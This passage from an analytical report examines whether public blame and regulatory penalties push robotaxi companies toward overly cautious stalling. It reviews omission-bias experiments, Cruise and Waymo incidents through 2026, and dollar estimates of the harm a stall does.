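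Kahl (2021) suggests in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* that this could lead manufacturers to make backup systems more passive, so that when they fail, it is more often by not intervening. That resembles the claim about robotaxis, but a robotaxi has no human driver to take the blame. When a slow remote assistant prolongs a stall, people may blame the assistant more than the software, but the same company is responsible for both.

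Kahl also describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car could brake in its lane, which might kill a pedestrian, or swerve, which might kill a bystander. When nobody knew the risk to the bystander, participants preferred a driverless car to stay in its lane, even if it had an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. They did not have the same preference for human drivers. So people may want driverless cars to be more passive than human drivers, at least when the risk of swerving is unknown.

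Other research suggests that people blame passive cars too. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that when somebody else caused a crash, participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. This was because the driverless car drew their attention and they thought about what else it could have done. After a crash like the one on US 101, people might imagine the stopped Waymo driving on to the next exit, and blame Waymo more than a court would.

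### Blame for robots that do nothing

Several experiments have found that people blame robots more than humans for failing to act. The experiments use versions of the trolley problem in which a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it, killing one other miner instead.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three such experiments with 633, 941 and 423 participants. In the first, people blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. The second experiment didn't reproduce this reversal, and the third reproduced it only weakly. People judged a humanoid robot and a disembodied AI system much as they judged a human.

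*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports two more experiments, one in Japan and one in both Japan and the United States. People again blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing, but they blamed robots even more for acting.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Machine acts | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, one driver, one pedestrian killed | 84.5 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
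| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

Higher numbers mean more blame. In every row, the extra blame for acting is smaller for the machine than for the human, and in two rows it is negative. If the public judges robotaxis the same way, omission bias should protect a robotaxi company less than it protects a human driver who blocks a lane.

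Komatsu and colleagues suggest this is because people can easily imagine why a person would hesitate to kill one miner to save four, and make allowances for it, but find it harder to imagine what a robot was thinking. Similarly, other drivers may forgive a person who freezes at a confusing intersection but have little sympathy for a Waymo that does the same.

About a quarter of the American participants in the second experiment said that a robot couldn't be blamed or that its designers were responsible. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out of the averages, but such answers matter for robotaxis because the public can easily blame the company.

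Experiments disagree about whether people blame machines and humans differently. In one described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people blamed an AI more than a human for diverting the train. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether the agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. But in the three military studies in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz), people held humans and machines to the same norms and still blamed them to different degrees.

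*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 earlier experiments whose authors concluded that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines by their results. If that is right, people should care less about whether a robotaxi moved or stopped and more about how much harm followed.

### Whether a stall counts as doing nothing

None of these experiments tested a stall. In Awad and colleagues' stories, the car keeps moving and kills somebody whether or not it swerves. In the trolley problem, four more people die if the bystander does nothing than if they act. A stall usually delays many people by a few minutes each, and the public may not see it as inaction.

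Spranca and colleagues found that judgments depended on several features that usually separate actions from omissions. Actions involve movement. Harmful omissions usually have another obvious cause, and the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent. The tennis player's silence has all the features of an omission, because his rival chose the dressing and would have eaten it even if the player had stayed at home.

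The stall on Mission Street had only some of these features. The Cruise cars weren't moving, but the bus would have got through without them, and nothing else was obviously blocking the street. People may therefore have seen the cars as causing the delay, in which case omission bias would have protected Cruise very little. A Waymo waiting at a dark traffic signal is closer to an ordinary omission, because people can also blame the power outage. We expect the public to forgive stalls during blackouts and floods more readily than stalls on a clear street.

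Braking sharply for no reason is a visible action, unlike failing to start when the light turns green. People might therefore judge a car more harshly for the braking, even if both delay the same bus for the same time.

### Other reasons to be angrier about crashes

People could condemn crashes more than stalls without any omission bias, most simply because crashes usually do more harm. In the van example, a crash does 1,000 times as much harm as a stall, so it should cause far more anger. A poll that found more anger about robotaxi crashes than about blocked streets would therefore not be evidence of bias. The claim is true only if people blame the company more per dollar of harm from a crash than per dollar of harm from a stall.

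People may also notice the harm from crashes more easily than the harm from stopping. In Ritov and Baron (1995), *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, people accepted less risk from a vaccine when they expected the decision maker to learn the outcome. The public usually learns what happened to a cyclist hit by a robotaxi, but if a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, nobody may ever know whether the patient would have recovered sooner without the delay. The stalled car is still easy for passersby to see and film.

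A crash also tends to have an identifiable victim, and people often respond more strongly to one known person than to harm spread across a group. The cyclist has a name and a family who can speak to reporters, while the riders delayed on Mission Street were strangers who each lost a little time. Malle and Scheutz found some evidence that attention to a victim affects how people judge machines. When they wrote that the robot directed the train "toward the single miner", the difference between robots and humans disappeared. But some stalls also have identifiable victims, such as the patient in a delayed ambulance, and some crashes only dent a parked car.

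Any of these explanations could make a company fear crashes more than stalls, but a regulator would respond to each differently. If people overlook the harm from stalls, publishing data on it should make them angrier about stalls. If they see the harm but excuse it because the car did nothing, publishing the data may change little. If crashes cause more anger only because they do more harm, there is no bias to correct.

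The 9-1-1 calls in San Francisco show that stalls bother people. But comparing complaints per stall with complaints per crash would be misleading. A stall in front of a full bus could produce a dozen complaints, while a serious crash on an empty street at 3 am might produce none. Complaints also don't measure how much blame people assign, or whether it is proportionate to the harm.

### An experiment on stalls

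A direct test would keep the harm equal and vary only whether the car caused it by moving or by waiting. Each participant would read one short news story about a delivery van that partly blocks a lane. For half of the participants, a car edges around the van and hits a cyclist, who spends two nights in the hospital and recovers fully. For the other half, the car waits behind the van and blocks an ambulance, and the delay keeps the patient in the hospital two extra nights before a full recovery.

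The researchers would also vary whether the car is a robotaxi or a taxi with a human driver, whether the story names the victim, and whether the harm appears in a video that day or in an official report months later. That makes 16 versions. Two more would describe events of the usual severity, one a stall that delays a bus for 13 minutes and the other a crash that breaks a cyclist's leg. Participants would rate how much the company or driver is to blame, suggest a payment to the victim, and say whether the city should restrict the service.

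| Comparison | What a difference in blame would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hitting the cyclist or blocking the ambulance, with equal hospital stays | Omission bias |
| Blocking the ambulance or delaying the bus | Severity matters |
| Same-day video or later report | Visibility matters |
| Named or unnamed victim | Identifiable victims matter |
| The gap between hitting and blocking, for robotaxis and for human drivers | People apply omission bias differently to machines |

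With 100 people for each of the 16 main versions, the first comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, less than a third of the average effect that Yeung and colleagues estimated. For the last comparison, the difference would have to be about 0.28 to give the same chance. Participants should also say whether the car broke a rule and whether it caused the harm, because either belief could explain a difference in blame. A cyclist hit by a car and a patient stuck in an ambulance are not perfectly comparable, so the researchers should repeat the test with other pairs of equal injuries.

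A second task would measure the risk at which people want the car to stop. Researchers could ask each participant how many 13-minute bus delays would be as bad as one cyclist's broken leg. They could then ask for the highest risk of breaking a cyclist's leg at which the car should pass the van instead of delaying the bus. Suppose someone answers 2,000 delays and a risk of 1 in 10,000. By that person's own values, the car should pass at any risk below 1 in 2,000, so the person wants a car that is five times too cautious. Because many people struggle with small probabilities, the researchers should also ask participants to choose between going and waiting at several stated risks.

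Public blame affects the cars only if companies anticipate it or regulators act on it. Researchers could give the same stories to robotaxi companies' safety staff and ask them to predict the public's ratings. If the staff expected the public to excuse a blocked ambulance far more readily than it actually does, the company would be basing its cars' caution on a misjudgment of public opinion. Publishing the survey might change that without any new penalty.

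## Comparing how regulators punish acting and stopping

A regulator can take away a robotaxi company's permits, so a company may fear regulators more than lawsuits or public anger. If regulators punish companies more when a car wrongly moves than when it wrongly stops, even though the danger is equal, companies have a reason to set the threshold for stopping too low. The table lists the main incidents since 2021. Several led to recalls. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company reports to NHTSA.

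| When | What the cars did | Harm | Official response | Delay before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign | Damage to property | California's DMV revoked the company's permit | Short |
| May 2022 to August 2023 | Cruise cars blocked streets and fire crews, and one collided with a fire truck | Delays and some crashes | Cruise halved its fleet under pressure from the DMV | Over 14 months from the first logged stalls, but less than a month from the fire truck crash |
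| October 2023 | A Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Severe injuries | Cruise lost its driverless permits | About three weeks |
| Up to 2024 | Cruise cars braked too hard or got stuck | Several rear-end crashes | Federal inquiry, then a recall | The inquiry closed in August 2024 |
| From September 2025 | Waymos passed stopped school buses | No reported collisions | Citations, federal investigations and a recall | 25 days from the first known case to the first inquiry |
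| October 2025 | A Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 | Two other vehicles collided, and two people had back pain | No known penalty | None so far |
| November 2025 | A Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot | Hospital visit, no broken bones | No known penalty | None so far |
| December 2025 | Waymos made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during a blackout | Congestion and delay | Questions from the CPUC | Waymo answered in January |
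| January 2026 | A Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica | One injury | Two federal inquiries | Waymo reported the crash the same day |
| April and May 2026 | 13 Waymos entered freeway construction zones | None | A recall, after Waymo paused its own freeway service | Three weeks from the last incidents to the recall decision |
| October and November 2026 | Waymos entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and one tried to pass police | None | California freeway ban, then a recall | Two to six days from the incident the DMV cited |

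### Cruise's stalls and its crashes

San Francisco began logging stalled Cruise cars in May 2022, but more than 14 months passed before any regulator restricted the company. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours. Within days, according to the California State Assembly, Cruise cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV only had the power to suspend or revoke a permit. It chose instead to work with Cruise on a voluntary 50 percent cut in its fleet.

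Officials did not ignore the stalls, since losing half its cars would have cost Cruise a large part of its fares. It is hard to say how much of the cut was for the stalls, because the fire truck crash happened in the same weeks. Officials had not cut the fleet during more than a year of blocked streets, which suggests that the crash mattered. But Cruise had just expanded, and the stalls may have become too frequent to overlook.

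Cruise lost its driverless permits about three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The DMV was responding both to the crash and to claims that Cruise had misrepresented it by pausing its video before it showed the dragging.

By June 2026 the DMV had taken formal action against only one other robotaxi developer, Pony.ai. A rounding error had shut down the driving system in one of its test cars, which crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit and required a safety driver when it restored the permit in 2022. Both companies lost permits after a moving car hit something. No company appears to have lost one for stalls alone, although two cases are too few to show a policy.

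The federal regulator NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for braking too hard or becoming immobilized, after complaints about needless braking and several rear-end crashes. It closed the inquiry in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software. By then Cruise had no driverless service in California, so the recall probably did it little harm. The case suggests that NHTSA will treat excessive caution as a defect if it leads to crashes. The agency has much less reason to act when a stalled car only delays a bus.

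### A dragged pedestrian and a trapped foot

In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale opened the door of a Waymo traveling at 35 mph and got out, according to Understanding AI. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In the Cruise crash, the car instead moved again after stopping and dragged a pedestrian.

Neither the Waymo nor the Cruise car seems to have recognized where the person was. Without that information, pulling over and staying still are both risky. Cities normally want a stopped robotaxi to pull over because that clears the lane, while staying still is normally the safest response to hitting someone.

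Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers probably studied the Cruise crash and may have made their cars more reluctant to move after a collision. If so, punishing Cruise for acting contributed to an injury from a Waymo car's inaction. This is plausible, but no public document confirms it.

A company that feared no penalty would also want its cars to wait. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 collisions with a pedestrian, moving the car would do $5 million of harm to someone trapped beneath it. Moving without checking would then do $50,000 of harm on average. If a minute's wait does $1,000 of harm on average, the car should wait while somebody checks. Moving becomes much safer once a remote assistant or a bystander knows that a wheel is on a foot and which way the car must roll to free it. Waiting was therefore a reasonable first response in Scottsdale, and the failure was taking eight minutes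 to free the foot.

These two cases can't show that regulators punish acting more than stopping. The pedestrian's injuries were far worse than the teenager's, the crashes happened in different states, and only Cruise faced claims that it had misled regulators. A fair comparison would need a case in which a car did equally serious harm by staying still.

### Assertive driving and school buses

Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025, as Bindley reported. Regulators don't appear to have objected to the change in general, but they did object when Waymos passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

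Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The features predated the problem, which appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

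In the model's terms, the car overestimated S, the harm from stopping. It calculated that it was holding up a bus, but the bus was waiting for children and would have stayed there anyway. The recall report therefore shows that software meant to prevent one kind of stall can put people at risk when its predictions are wrong, but not that Waymo knowingly accepted more danger in exchange for faster trips.

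After the repair, the cars stay still for a school bus with flashing lights, even if they seem to be in its way. This narrow change shouldn't stop them from making way for an ordinary city bus. But a company that wanted to avoid further trouble might be tempted to weaken the feature everywhere, which would make stalls like the one on Mission Street more likely.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry on October 17, 2025, after seeing media reports. This was less than four weeks after the first known case on September 22, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated the software in 3,067 cars during November and decided on a recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

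Austin's school district had counted more cases. According to The Robot Report, the district told Waymo that robotaxis had illegally passed its buses 19 times that school year, once while a student was still in the road. Five of those cases came after Waymo had assured the district that an update would fix the problem. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during the times the district had requested. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, then looked into further cases from January 2026.

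On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. By then, more than 13 months after the first known case, no regulator appears to have restricted where or when Waymos could drive because of the problem.

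Waymo's case suggests that regulators do not always punish acting severely. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a repair, which endangered children, yet the company faced less severe restrictions than Cruise had in August 2023, when many of the complaints were about stalls. This is partly because different agencies were responsible. NHTSA works mainly through investigations and recalls, while California's DMV controls the permits and can limit a company's service directly.

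### The 2026 freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognize the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

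A passenger quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) said his Waymo went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from police. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, from Transport Topics, reports that none of the 13 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

Waymo's own safety committee took the cars off freeways the day after the Bay Area incidents. The fix made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that limited freeway driving resumed in late June and that the service was returning to the public by late July.

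Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the last three came only days after an update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes.

Another Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers weave a patrol car across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Human drivers usually know to stay back, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

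The DMV's freeway ban of November 11 covered both Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, despite the corrective measures taken after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). He cited the traffic break and an incident near Burlingame in which three Waymos had entered a closed section of Highway 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to November 5, but it may be the one that the recall documents date to November 9. The ban came six days after the incident if Potter's date is right, or two days after it if the incident happened on November 9.

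Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The company also stopped freeway trips elsewhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the pause covered all five areas where Waymo had offered freeway trips.

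Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars on November 19 over a problem with closed freeway lanes. It had no final repair, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Waymo filed another recall the same day, over hand-directed traffic. That recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer who was then briefly hidden from its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

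### Whether moving drew the harsher penalty

Two kinds of incident on US 101 offer the best comparison. No regulator appears to have penalized Waymo for the October 2025 stop that led to a crash there. In November 2026 three Waymos drove into a construction zone on the same highway without hitting anything, and Waymo lost access to every freeway in the state.

Both incidents involved the same company, and nobody accused it of hiding either one. The stop did more harm, but regulators penalized the company for the incursions instead. This is some evidence that regulators punish acting more harshly than stopping.

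The two cases also differ in other ways, though. The stop was an isolated event caused by a routing error, while the incursions continued after two attempts to fix them. A regulator trying to prevent future harm should respond more strongly to a recurring problem. The DMV also had fewer options in October 2025, when a freeway ban would probably have required Waymo's consent.

#### Danger to road workers

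A car's mistakes are unusually dangerous in construction zones, because people work there on foot and expect no traffic. A car at 65 mph also has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. The absence of injuries in 2026 is weak evidence about the risk, since a few dozen incursions could all end harmlessly even if each had a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone.

Nobody has published an estimate of that chance, but rough arithmetic shows how much the judgment depends on it. If all 1,593 stops in the blackout were stalls and each did $200 of harm, the total was about $319,000. Using the earlier figure of $10 million for a death, the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 would have done the same expected harm if each had about a 1 in 350 chance of killing someone. At 1 in 100, their expected harm would have been more than three times the blackout's, and a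 harsher response to them would have been justified. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about a third of the blackout's.

The official response to the blackout was mild by comparison. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call, according to the California State Assembly. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the cars off the streets. Waymo suspended rides that evening, but the blackout does not seem to have led to a fine or a permit restriction. Waymo changed its software within days, which gave regulators less reason to act than they had after the repeated freeway incursions.

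#### Honesty with regulators

Cruise's loss of its permits is weak evidence about how regulators punish acting and stopping, because the company may have lost them mainly for what it told the DMV. Waymo's crash in Santa Monica offers a rough check. A moving Waymo hit a child there in January 2026, and the company told federal investigators the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB both opened inquiries, but Waymo kept its permits, so regulators evidently don't shut down every company whose car hits a pedestrian. However, the child was hit at 6 mph and the Cruise victim had much worse injuries, so candor isn't the only difference between the two cases.

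A penalty for dishonesty shouldn't affect when cars stop, because a company can avoid it by showing regulators the whole video of a crash, however often its cars stop. But if executives at other companies remember only that Cruise collapsed after its car moved with a woman underneath, they may draw the wrong lesson and program their cars to stay still too often.

#### The limited powers before 2026

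Until April 2026 the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit, or ask a company to make changes voluntarily. A regulator with such blunt powers will leave most small harms unpunished. Suppose it suspends a company only after a single event that does at least $5 million of harm. A severe crash could reach that level, but a fleet could stall 20,000 times a year, doing $200 of harm each time and $4 million in total, without any penalty.

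This would produce unequal penalties even if no official were biased against acting. The inequality can still do harm, because a developer responds to the penalties it expects, whatever the regulator's reasons. In the model, the lack of penalties for small stalls keeps b low. If regulators penalized crashes more heavily than stalls only in proportion to their greater harm, the threshold would stay where it should be.

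Regulators also can't respond to stalls they don't hear about, and companies didn't have to report immobilized cars to the DMV until its 2026 rules.

The record so far supports a limited version of the claim. Regulators have acted faster and more forcefully against dangerous movement than against stalls that mainly cause delay. The two incidents on US 101 suggest this may hold even when a stop causes a crash. But the school bus cases show that dangerous movement can continue for a year without any restriction, and the reduction of Cruise's fleet shows that stalls can contribute to a serious penalty. Much of the remaining difference could come from the risk to workers, repeated failures to fix a problem and the DMV's lack of milder penalties.

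The DMV can now limit a company's roads, hours or fleet size without suspending its permit, as it did with the freeway ban. A fairer test would come if a company said it had fixed the problem and its cars then blocked intersections in another outage. If the DMV restricted the company's service within a week, as it did in November 2026, it would be hard to argue that the department punishes companies only for how their cars move.

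## Putting a price on the harm from a stop

To tell whether companies pay too little for stalls, a regulator needs to know how much harm a stall does. The earlier examples assumed $200, which is the cost of delay if 150 people lose four minutes each (ten hours in total) and an hour is worth $20. A fuller estimate uses official values and adds the risk of a late ambulance, the risk of another crash and the time of public employees.

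Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis*, expect the side effects of robotaxis to fall on people other than the companies and their riders. The estimates below count only harm to those other people, so they leave out lost fares and manual retrievals by the company's own staff. They also leave out fines, because a fine transfers money from one party to another and is not a loss to society. The US Department of Transportation (2024) treats fares and tolls the same way.

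### Delay

The cost of delay is the number of people held up, times the hours each one loses, times the value of an hour. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, lists the federal value for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars, so ten lost hours cost $218. California's own model uses $16.45 in 2021 dollars, which would give about $165 for the same ten hours.

Time spent standing or waiting at a stop counts double, at $43.60 an hour. Drivers sitting in a queue get the ordinary rate.

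The 45 riders on the Mission Street bus lost 13 minutes each. At the ordinary rate that comes to $213, and the driver's time adds $9, so delaying this one bus cost about as much as delaying the 150 people in the first example. If a full bus with 40 people seated and 20 standing were held for the same 13 minutes, the riders' time would cost $378, half of it from the 20 who are standing. If another 60 people farther along the route also waited 13 minutes longer, they would add $567. With the driver, the total would be about $950, most of it from the people waiting farther along the route.

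Delay also grows faster than the length of the stall, because each extra minute adds more cars to the queue and keeps the earlier ones waiting. If nobody can get past, the total delay in car-minutes is

n × m × T² / (2 × (m − n)),

where n is the number of cars arriving each minute, m the number that can leave each minute once the lane clears, and T the length of the stall in minutes. With 6 cars arriving and 18 able to leave, a ten-minute stall causes 450 car-minutes of delay. The US Department of Transportation puts 1.34 people in the average car at weekday peak hours, so that is again about ten hours, or $219. A five-minute stall costs $55 and a 20-minute stall $876. Halving the length of a stall therefore removes three quarters of the delay.

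Traffic engineers often say that every minute of a blocked freeway lane causes four minutes of delay. The National Academies' *Development of Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* (2022) advises using this rule with caution, and only for congested periods. The ratio depends on how busy the road is. By the formula, when traffic is at 80 percent of capacity, the queue takes four minutes to clear for each minute of complete blockage. In the city example, where traffic is at a third of capacity, it takes half a minute. The rule also doesn't include how many people are in the queue, so it can't produce a dollar figure without a traffic count.

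All of this treats four minutes lost by 150 people as equal to ten hours lost by one person, a convention that some people will reject. Many of the 150 would have spent the four minutes looking at their phones, but a few may have missed a train.

### A late ambulance

The expected cost of delaying an ambulance depends on four quantities: the chance that the stall blocks one, the chance that the patient's survival depends on speed, how much the delay lowers that patient's chance of survival, and the value of a life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million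 to prevent one expected death.

Cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping, has the best evidence on delay. *Timing is survival*, by Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2026), cites earlier findings that survival falls by 5 to 12 percent per minute, and models it as

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀),

where S₀ is the survival rate at the usual response time t₀, and r is the share of it lost with each further minute, which they set at 7 percent.

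The 7 percent is a share of the survival rate, not 7 percentage points, so the harm from a delay depends on the starting rate. Survival to hospital discharge is below 10 percent in most Asian and European registries, according to *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2026). Starting from 10 percent, a one-minute delay lowers survival by 0.7 percentage points, a loss valued at about $99,000. Johansen and colleagues start from 47.7 percent for the city of Bergen, and at that rate the same delay would cost about $474,000.

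Patient records support the smaller figure. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) analyzed 553,426 cardiac arrests in Japan. Each extra minute of response time multiplied the odds of surviving without serious brain damage by 0.89, which would lower a 10 percent chance to 9 percent. *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes* (Sund, 2013) estimated that ambulances arriving a minute sooner in Stockholm would raise survival from 3.9 to 4.6 percent.

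#### The chance of blocking a crew

The December 2025 blackout gives a rough idea of how often a stall delays an ambulance. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) described three cases in which Waymos interfered with Fire Department crews that day. In one, a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. That was one blocked ambulance among the 1,593 stops that Waymo logged.

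The agency didn't report what was wrong with the patient. If it was a cardiac arrest, with a 10 percent chance of survival at the normal response time, a 40-minute delay would have cut that chance to about 0.5 percent. That loss would be worth $1.34 million, more than four times the earlier estimate of $319,000 for all the stops together. But most ambulance calls aren't cardiac arrests. If 1 in 100 is, the expected cost of the delay was $13,400, which adds only about $8 to the estimated cost of each of the 1,593 stops.

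The average is small, but it hides how rare blocked ambulances are and how much the harm depends on location. A regulator who priced a random sample of 100 stalls would have a 94 percent chance of finding no blocked ambulance, and would probably put the cost of emergencies at zero. On a street that an ambulance uses once an hour, with no way around a stalled car, a ten-minute stall has about a 1 in 6 chance of blocking an ambulance and would delay it by about five minutes. Even if only 1 patient in 100 is in cardiac arrest, the expected cost is about $700, more than three times the cost of the delay to everyone else.

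Counting other emergencies would raise these figures, since minutes can also matter for a stroke or heavy bleeding. Fires are harder to price because the damage depends on the building and on which crew is late. During the blackout, a Waymo blocked a fire unit heading to an active fire near Grant Avenue, but another unit had reached the fire within four minutes of dispatch.

### Further crashes

Traffic researchers call a crash that results from an earlier incident a secondary crash. Goodall (2017), in *Probability of Secondary Crash Occurrence on Freeways*, studied 75 miles of Interstate 66 in Virginia during 2014 and found one secondary crash for every 54 disabled vehicles. Goodall fitted the probability as

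P = e^Y / (1 + e^Y), with Y = −2.836 + 0.006985t + 0.000162d

if the incident caused congestion. Here t is its length in minutes and d the number of vehicles that met it or its queue. Without congestion, the first number is −4.459.

When a car blocks one of three freeway lanes for ten minutes while 4,500 vehicles an hour approach, the formula gives a 6.6 percent chance of a secondary crash if traffic backs up and 1.4 percent if it doesn't. The US Department of Transportation values a crash that only damages property at $9,500, one that injures someone at $329,500 and a fatal one at $14.8 million, in 2023 dollars. If three in ten secondary crashes injure someone and none is fatal, the average cost per crash is about $105,000. The expected cost of a secondary crash is then $7,000 with congestion and $1,500 without. If 1 crash in 200 were fatal, the average cost per crash would rise to about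 $180,000.

On a busy freeway like this one, the delay to other drivers probably costs less than the danger to them. The National Academies found that blocking one of three lanes cuts capacity by 45 to 50 percent. If the freeway normally carries 6,000 vehicles an hour and loses half of that for ten minutes, the delay costs about $1,200.

Some of this risk would remain however quickly the car moved, since Goodall's formula gives a risk of about 5 percent in congestion even for a very short stop. Lengthening the stop from ten minutes to twenty adds only 1.3 percentage points. Under Goodall's rule of thumb for heavy traffic, the risk rises faster, by one point every two or three minutes, so clearing a car a minute sooner could be worth anywhere from about $140 to $530.

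The figures may also be too high. Goodall counted every crash that happened during the incident and within half a mile upstream, and some of those would have happened anyway. The City of Houston (2015), which had a program for clearing stalled cars quickly, listed other studies that counted crashes up to two miles upstream and as much as two hours later.

*Reduction of Secondary Crashes*, a resolution of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, puts the increase in the likelihood of a secondary crash at 2.8 percent for every minute that an incident remains a hazard. That figure is far too high to be in percentage points. If it were, a ten-minute stall would have a 28 percent chance of causing a crash, but the disabled vehicles on Interstate 66 stayed for 27 minutes on average and caused a crash about 2 percent of the time.

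#### City streets

These freeway rates don't apply to city streets, where cars approach more slowly and drivers expect obstructions. As a crude check, San Francisco logged at least 203 incidents by April 2023 and described only one secondary crash, near Shrader and Oak streets. Most incidents probably went unreported, so the true rate was likely well below 1 in 200. The totals below assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a secondary crash for a ten-minute stall on a busy street, which costs about $105, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200.

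### Public employees' time

The dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout took two hours and 36 minutes in all. In at least four incidents, emergency crews moved stalled cars themselves. At the substation where the outage began, firefighters had to move a Waymo to let more units in.

The federal guidance doesn't put a price on the work dispatchers and firefighters do when a car stops. At an assumed $100 per person per hour for pay, benefits and equipment, the dispatchers' calls cost $260, or 16 cents per stop. Four firefighters who spend 15 minutes moving a car cost $100.

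Wages understate the harm in an emergency, though. Dispatchers received about 40 percent more 9-1-1 calls that day than on an average day, and the Fire Department received 58 percent more calls for service. The longest call to Waymo cost only $88 in wages, but the greater harm is that other callers may have waited longer.

### Three worked totals

The minor stall lasts two minutes on a quiet street where two cars arrive each minute. The typical stall blocks a busy street for ten minutes, as in the queue example. The severe stall lasts 40 minutes and combines the worst reported delays from the blackout, when one Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and another held up a transit vehicle for 41. It traps 20 cars, a full bus and an ambulance. Another 220 drivers lose three minutes each on a detour, and 60 people at later bus stops wait an extra 15 minutes.

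| Cost to other people | Minor | Typical | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | $2 ($0 to $20) | $220 ($50 to $1,200) | $2,600 ($700 to $5,400) |
| Late ambulance | Under $1 ($0 to $5) | $5 ($1 to $50) | $13,400 ($0 to $1.34 million) |
| Further crashes | $7 ($1 to $35) | $105 ($20 to $530) | $420 ($80 to $2,100) |
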